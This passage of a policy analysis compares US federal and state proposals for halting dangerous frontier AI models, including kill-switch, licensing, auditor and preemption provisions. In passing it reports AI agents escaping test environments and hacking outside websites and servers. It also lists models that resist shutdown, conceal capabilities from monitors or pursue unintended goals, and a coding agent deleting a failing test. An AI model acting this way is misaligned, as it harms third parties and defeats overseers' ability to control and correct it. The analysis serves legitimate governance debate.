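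This clause would stop a secretary from using an export letter to avert an AI catastrophe, but it might not have stopped Lutnick's letter, which cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could likewise claim to be keeping a model away from foreign spies. The clause applies if catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason, so a judge could question the official explanation, but the developer would need evidence of the real reason. Officials would therefore keep more freedom to use export law if they claimed a danger less serious than a catastrophe.

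The clause might also cover informal pressure, since it applies to actions whose "purpose or effect" is to limit a model. But declaring the GPT-5.6 request unenforceable would have done little for OpenAI, because it chose to comply.

### A standard for three sizes of developer

The bill's common standard imposes more duties on developers with higher revenue and spending. Both are totals for the previous 36 months, including affiliates. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

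| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use |
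| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework. Emergency orders would be the government's main power over such a laboratory, because they apply to developers in all three tiers. Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which is an odd choice when training keeps getting more efficient.

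The annual auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. An IVO, licensed by the new under secretary, judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. It can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. At least every six months, it reports to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO has seven days to say whether that response is adequate.

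If an IVO finds that a model's inadequate safeguards create an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary would then consider an emergency order. If IVOs are competent and independent, these referrals could alert the government to a danger sooner and more reliably than a call from a rival or investor.

The bill gives IVOs some reason to point out problems. An IVO could lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to carry out its recommendations. But nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct.

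The power to halt models would take effect before the standard. Section 8 has no delayed start, while existing large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The duty to hire an IVO would start a year after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work. Until then, the secretary could halt models without the evidence that IVOs are meant to supply.

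### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this standard as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a one-in-100 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. A further safeguard that cost $100 million and halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, fifty times its cost, but the developer could pass the test without it. A better test would also require the developer to have taken every precaution worth its cost.

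The test allows more risk as a model becomes more useful, so the most capable models could be allowed the most risk. That is defensible if the benefits are widely shared, but much of the value may go to the developer and its customers while others bear the losses. An IVO would also have to estimate a new model's risks and benefits with very little experience of either.

An emergency order depends on the risk alone, so the secretary can issue one without applying this test. A model could therefore pass its IVO assessment and still be halted.

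### Who decides on release

Under the July text, developers would still decide whether to release a model. A developer's safety framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it internally, but no official or auditor has to approve the decision. The bill allows fines for failing to hire an IVO or refusing it access, but sets no penalty for releasing a model that the IVO considers inadequately protected. Only an emergency order could stop that release, and such an order would require an imminent catastrophic risk.

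The under secretary might be able to narrow this gap through the minimum requirements that Commerce would write for safety frameworks. A developer would have to comply with its own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million a day, so requiring every framework to forbid release above a certain level of risk would come close to an enforceable release standard. The bill is unclear on whether the minimum requirements could go that far.

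*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a national, risk-based framework. A statement in the July release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts more weight on disclosure, arguing that incidents like that week's escape of an AI system from its developer's testing environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The case for leaving release decisions with developers is presumably that publicity and outside scrutiny will make them careful, with emergency orders in reserve. That may work for a company worried about its reputation, but it offers little protection from one that thinks it must release first to survive.

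Employees may be the first to notice that a release decision was careless. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The July text does let members of the public, presumably including employees, report critical safety incidents confidentially. But a developer can break the rules without causing an incident, and the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting one. The sponsors' June discussion draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

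### What changed on state law

The known change in Trahan's November revision concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption was already central to the deal behind the bill. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

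The July bill replaced this with a narrower ban that had no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

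The ban covered more developers than the federal duties did. It protected anyone who builds an AI model, including companies that had never trained one above 10²⁶ operations. The federal bill would not have required such a company to report a catastrophic incident, and the ban would have kept states from requiring it.

In November, Trahan changed the clause to "floor preemption", which would make the federal rules a minimum and keep state laws that protect people more. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement, which promised the full text later. The tech industry has been campaigning for one set of national rules, and Broadband Breakfast questions whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws they face now. Developers would know the minimum they had to meet everywhere but would still have to check each state for stricter rules.

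The revision could also affect who may halt a model. Section 8's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, and the July ban on state rules did not mention shutdown orders, so a state could argue that it could still create its own emergency power. But the July text would have stopped a state from requiring a safety certificate before release. Under a federal floor, a state might be able to defend that requirement as more protective, depending on how the final text defines "more protective."

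## Rival US proposals and what the developers ask for

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could halt a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Rival proposals would give the decision to another official or a judge. They range from blocking every unapproved release to blocking none. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

The two most far-reaching proposals are very new. On 19 November, three House members released an outline of what became the draft SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (press release, via Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would set up a new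 regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

The table's entries for the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft are based on press accounts, and a dash marks a point missing from those accounts.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Evidence | Length | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" if the developer requests a hearing | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | Mostly after a final order |
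| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A listed incident has already happened | The secretary's determination | No limit | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Any release without approval | Assessment by independent verification organizations | Until approval | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | A model seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | — | — |
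| Senate duty-of-care talks | Commerce, perhaps with a court | The government considers a model unsafe | Developer's proof of precautions; government audits | Undecided | Developer could sue |
| Anthropic's October draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophe from listed causes | Detailed case from Commerce | — | Before any halt |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | The developer | None | Compulsory government test | Until the test ends or its deadline passes | No halt to review |

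### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would have to keep a working means of shutting their models down, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident and excludes anything that happens during structured testing:

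- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Because the incident must already have happened, Homeland Security could not stop a release based on alarming test results. It probably could not have ordered the June halt either, since the complaint then was about what users might get Fable to do. But a secretary would have to show a judge only that an event took place, which is easier than defending a forecast.

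The definition of loss of control is very broad, though. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a model gaining access to its own weights without permission, but they do not limit the definition. The main restraint is that an order must be proportionate to the incident, so a minor lapse should lead only to a minor order.

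The exclusion for testing makes it unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing, and Homeland Security could reply that the test ended once the agents reached the open internet. Roll Call reported that one of the models involved was still unreleased. The bill applies to companies that offer a covered technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, no model would qualify in the year of its release. The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment, and could extend them to new models then.

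An order could cut off one account, all users or the whole model, and it would have no expiry date. The company would have to preserve the weights and logs so that investigators could study what went wrong. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The secretary would then have five days to answer, silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force throughout. But the company could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit immediately, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a judge might not see the evidence for a provisional order for 45 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

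The duty to build a shutdown mechanism has support beyond the bill's sponsors. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Developers can already switch off hosted models, but the bill would also have Homeland Security consider requiring finer controls that would make a halt much less disruptive, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

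The secretary would have to consider how companies make their weights available when deciding whom the law covers. That could lead to an exemption for open-weight models or to a rule that their publishers cannot meet.

### Approval before release

Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval to release an advanced model. Independent verification organizations like those in the FRONTIER Act would assess it. Officials could block a release just by withholding approval, so doubt about a model would count against the developer. That is useful if dangers are hard to spot in advance, but if the regulator is short of staff, safe models would be delayed along with dangerous ones. A licensing law therefore needs a firm deadline for decisions, which would also help it in court.

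The draft SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions, although Schiff's own bill leaves the testing to private organizations. On-site evaluators could notice a problem like the Hugging Face break-in before it harmed outsiders. They might also grow too close to the engineers they work beside, a familiar risk with resident inspectors.

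Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This appears to be a lower bar than imminent catastrophe, so the standards would be an important limit on the secretary's discretion. But Hashim and colleagues report that emergency halting powers would begin almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. The power to halt models would therefore take effect before the standards meant to guide it, as under the FRONTIER Act.

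The draft also goes beyond individual models by letting CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what they put into developing new models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, so a limit on computing power or another input would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability growth.

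Compulsory testing had supporters in Congress before this year. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models and that developers who released one without taking part face daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senate Democrats have since proposed an AI Safety Board that would have 45 days of access to a model before release, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked their bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further and want Congress to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

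### The Senate's duty of care

The duty of care in September's Senate draft came out of talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products.

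This arrangement makes the company explain itself, which is sensible because the company knows its own safeguards best. But Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". In ordinary negligence cases, courts often look at what careful firms in the same industry do. With only a handful of frontier developers, courts could end up judging each company by safety frameworks that it and its rivals wrote.

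The negotiators had not settled who could block a release. They discussed involving the federal courts when the government wanted to stop a model it considered unsafe, and companies would have been able to challenge the decision there.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, as Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed six principles of her own in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

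Newsweek notes that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, so they have little reason to accept a bill now that overrides state laws. To enact a law, they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules.

### Anthropic's two proposals

On 10 June, two days before Commerce shut off Fable, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework and an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) summarises the proposal as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

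The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October, would set much stricter limits on a halt. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a halt would require an imminent threat of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

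Under the draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

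Anthropic has a commercial interest in these proposals. The Commerce Department would almost certainly have failed to get such an order in June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, so weak rules for evaluators would also save Anthropic money. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

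A company spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and said they matched the June framework. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim is scathing about the draft overall but says its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

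Anthropic also has good reason to want a judge involved, given the June order and Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. A judge who owed officials no deference would offer real protection against similar orders and further retaliation.

That does not justify the rest of the draft. An emergency order that expired within days unless a judge extended it would offer similar protection. Requiring Commerce to win in court first would leave the model available during the case, which would be worst for an open-weight model about to be published.

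Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the judge must consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The objection is only partly right, because Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophic threat. After that, though, the instruction to consider the harm from blocking could only give the judge reasons to refuse the order. The instruction should cover both kinds of harm or be removed.

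### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would require the government's CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but would not let it block deployment. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Developers would also publish their safety frameworks and hire outside auditors every year. They would remain liable for severe harms, and following the rules would not give them blanket protection.

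In a clause-by-clause commentary on the blueprint, Khan points out that the test would matter only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with releases. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it was going to test. Khan worries most that Congress could override state laws in a day, while the tests and auditors meant to replace them might take years to put in place.

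The deadline is particularly valuable to OpenAI, which later that month had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 for a review with no fixed end. Khan considers the blueprint's focus on catastrophic risks defensible, but also convenient for a company selling consumer products, because it leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination.

OpenAI argues in the blueprint that elected governments should make the rules and that targeting only the gravest risks spares start-ups. Supporters of the blueprint can add that compulsory testing goes further than the voluntary review Trump ordered on the same day, and that a deadline stops officials from delaying a model indefinitely. But a review process can have both a deadline and a veto, as De Mooy's proposal for a maximum review period shows.

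The other large developers have taken less detailed positions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, as quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). He calls for binding law but does not specify there who could stop a model. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the September accord at the White House, which leaves release decisions with the companies. The accord suits a developer that wants to appear responsible without risking a launch date, but signing it does not prove that a company would oppose a statute. Nvidia has a direct interest in how a law treats open-weight models because it defends them and sells the chips that run them.

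Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who is leaving office, said on X that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who vote on those laws. His criticism applies most directly to Anthropic's draft, but several developers have been trying to shape federal rules. The criticism is a good reason to check who benefits from each clause, although a proposal that benefits its author can still be sound.

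### Political leverage or binding standards

People who oppose any power to block releases worry about how officials would use it. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute in Florida, Loesel (2026) argues that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might start by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China, where a registration scheme became licensing once regulators began withholding approval over a model's political content. Loesel thinks voluntary testing by CAISI gives the government what it needs without that power.

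The pressure that officials put on Anthropic and OpenAI in June supported Loesel's May warning about leverage. But officials needed no licensing law to apply that pressure, so declining to legislate leaves them with considerable leverage and few rules on how to use it. A narrow statute with prompt court review would do more to prevent the abuse Loesel fears. A later Congress could still widen the law, however carefully it is drafted.

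Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They also asked for compulsory independent evaluations before internal and external deployment, and for federal rules that would let states go further. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies.

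They argue that disclosure alone cannot make a company safe, because a developer that writes its own safety framework can write a weak one and be completely open about following it. The letter adds that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A recent Reuters report, recounted by Irwin, supports this claim. It said that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and that company officials kept quiet for weeks after learning of it.

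Of the proposals described here, the SAFE AI draft comes closest to what the coalition wants. Hashim and colleagues say the revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal safety standards, and Anthropic's draft would prevent Commerce from ever writing them. But a legal power to set standards would achieve little without people able to do the work. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which also argues for compulsory vetting, says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. Unless Congress raised that budget, CAISI would probably have to rely on the developers' experts to write the standards.

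## State law: California's shutdown proposal and New York's RAISE Act

While Congress argued over a federal power to halt models, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that went further and would have banned the release of dangerous models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom now wants the state to be able to shut models down.

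### SB 1047 and the veto

California's *SB 1047* would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The ban would also have applied to internal use, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

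Before training began, a developer also had to be able to shut the model down completely, which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. This duty did not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. The bill did not require anyone to approve a release. The developer judged the risk first, and if that judgement looked wrong, the attorney general could sue and ask a judge for an injunction.

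The release ban would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal test and so probably fell under the exception for evaluation. The shutdown duty would have been more useful, because OpenAI would have needed a tested way to stop its agents before it trained the model behind them.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* reports that he objected mainly because it targeted every large model regardless of risk, when it should have focused on high-risk models of all sizes. In the veto message, which a California Assembly analysis quotes, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

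The objection had some merit, because training compute is a poor measure of danger. But the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which suggests he was at least as worried about how much SB 1047 required of developers as about which models it covered.

### Disclosure without a brake

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report avoided the more divisive parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown mechanism, according to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*. The California Legislature passed *SB 53* that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

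Under SB 53, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must explain how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. A California Assembly (2025) analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill set no particular standard for the frameworks and, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

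SB 53 can still discourage a release indirectly. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some level of risk, releasing one breaks the law. However, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for any company the rule covers, and the company can make a weaker promise in its next framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

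The reporting duty also has a gap. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and points to greater catastrophic risk. A company whose AI agents broke into someone else's servers without hurting anyone could argue that it did not have to report the break-in.

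### Why Newsom came back to the kill switch

By September 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, and several industry leaders had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the governor's change of position to the public alarm that followed. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate, and AI safety gives him an issue on which he clearly disagrees with President Trump. Still, the incidents were the kind of evidence he had said was missing in 2024.

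The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, did not give any official the power to stop a model. It told the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers;
- having IVOs check the documents that developers must file;
- requiring a "kill switch", with an IVO verifying that it keeps working;
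- adding loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones to those that developers must report.

The order also set deadlines for carrying out two new laws. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that a state framework for IVOs was enacted on 9 September. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, so California could pass a law requiring these inspections before any state-approved inspector exists.

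### What the November report proposes

California published the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

The report proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown if a model poses a credible, imminent threat that its developer cannot or will not address. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would stay in effect during the review. The Supreme Court accepted the same arrangement for dangerous mines in *Hodel*.

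The condition about the developer matters most in practice. The state would have no ground for an order against a company that contains the danger itself, so a company has a reason to act quickly and tell officials what it has done. In the June dispute over Fable, the two sides disagreed on whether Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw. A California official would have to settle that question before issuing an order, or at least be ready to defend an answer in court. The condition also covers a company that is willing to act but has lost control of its model. An order to such a company would achieve little unless cloud providers were also required to help.

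For that reason, much of the report is about preparing containment before an emergency. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models. They would also have to prepare containment measures at several levels, which an independent body would verify. For instance, an operator who can cut off one agent's network access may never need to turn off a model that thousands of hospitals and businesses are using.

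California's proposal would give developers 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story carried by Lost Coast Outpost. It would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. An emergency power is of little use if officials learn of the emergency two weeks later, so the shorter deadline may improve safety as much as the shutdown order.

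The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also calls for a common standard. It says the state should set baseline requirements, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed a proposal to classify a company as a "large" developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. The proposal would cover well-funded laboratories with no sales, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier.

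Finally, the report recommends standby authority to cap automated AI research. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to this research, and officials could leave the authority unused until the disclosures gave them cause for concern. That is milder than a ban, although Charlie Bullock of LawAI joked that the state was "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT", in a comment collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

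### The decisions left to the legislature

The report does not settle which official would order a shutdown. The Office of Emergency Services already receives the incident reports and is used to acting quickly, but it has little experience judging AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta enforces SB 53, but he sued OpenAI the week the report came out, and a company might reasonably doubt that an official suing it could judge an emergency impartially. A governor would have political authority but also political motives. An expert office that reports to none of them would probably be best, if the state can hire people good enough to run it.

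It is also undecided who would choose and pay the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to keep working with them. The report suggests that lawmakers consider letting state officials assign auditors to companies. This would reduce the pressure Saurous described, but developers would still have to trust an outsider with their most valuable secrets.

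Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". When the legislature opened on 7 December, members introduced several AI bills, which are still only proposals. Mowshowitz (2026) supports two of them in *RTFB*. AB 1, which the Assembly's speaker co-authored, would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers spend on AI research, make them wait before using a new model for such research, and possibly restrict how fast capabilities grow. Mowshowitz concedes that a year ago he would have feared the state would implement a bill like SB 27 badly. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

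### How New York's release ban disappeared

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original text barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. As with SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have sued afterwards. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

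Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to SB 53. They removed the release ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is much shorter than California's. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not forbid any release, but a developer can be fined for breaking the promises in its own framework.

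| Measure | Does it forbid a release? | Shutdown | Deadline for incident reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer must be able to do it | 72 hours | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | No | No requirement | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| RAISE Act as passed | Yes, if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No requirement | 72 hours | Amended before taking effect |
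| RAISE Act as amended | No | No requirement | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California's November report | Perhaps, depending on the state's standards | State could order it | 48 hours | Recommendations only |

Both states considered a release ban that developers would apply to themselves, and both adopted disclosure requirements instead. Unlike the two failed bans, the proposal in the November report would have a public official make the decision in an emergency.

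A state can also try to halt a model without an AI statute. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for emergency order to halt ChatGPT development*). He wants the company to stop building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Seeking an injunction protects developers better than California's proposal but would be slow in an emergency.

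### Federal attempts to override the states

When California's academics published their advice in June 2025, federal lawmakers were considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. The Senate later removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried executive action. In December 2025 he signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directing officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered onerous. California Governor Gavin Newsom accused Trump and David Sacks of "running a con" in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the order's force depends on whether the administration wins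 in court and how badly a state needs the money.

The 2026 proposals differ mainly in what states would get in return for giving up their powers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from adding to them. That would have limited state law to disclosure requirements and prevented California from adding a power to shut models down. Newsweek warns that the Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft could also conflict with California's new bills. Because Trahan now backs a federal floor and Democrats are about to control Congress, California probably has at least several months to legislate before Congress could stop it.

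### Can one state switch off a model for everyone?

Even without a federal statute, the Constitution limits how a state can regulate business elsewhere. It gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. A shutdown law that treated every developer alike would avoid the discrimination problem, but a worldwide halt would raise the problem of excessive burden.

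The leading case favours California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of them. The Court rejected the argument that a law is invalid merely because it has large practical effects elsewhere. California could therefore forbid the sale of a dangerous model to Californians, even if the developer then withdrew it everywhere.

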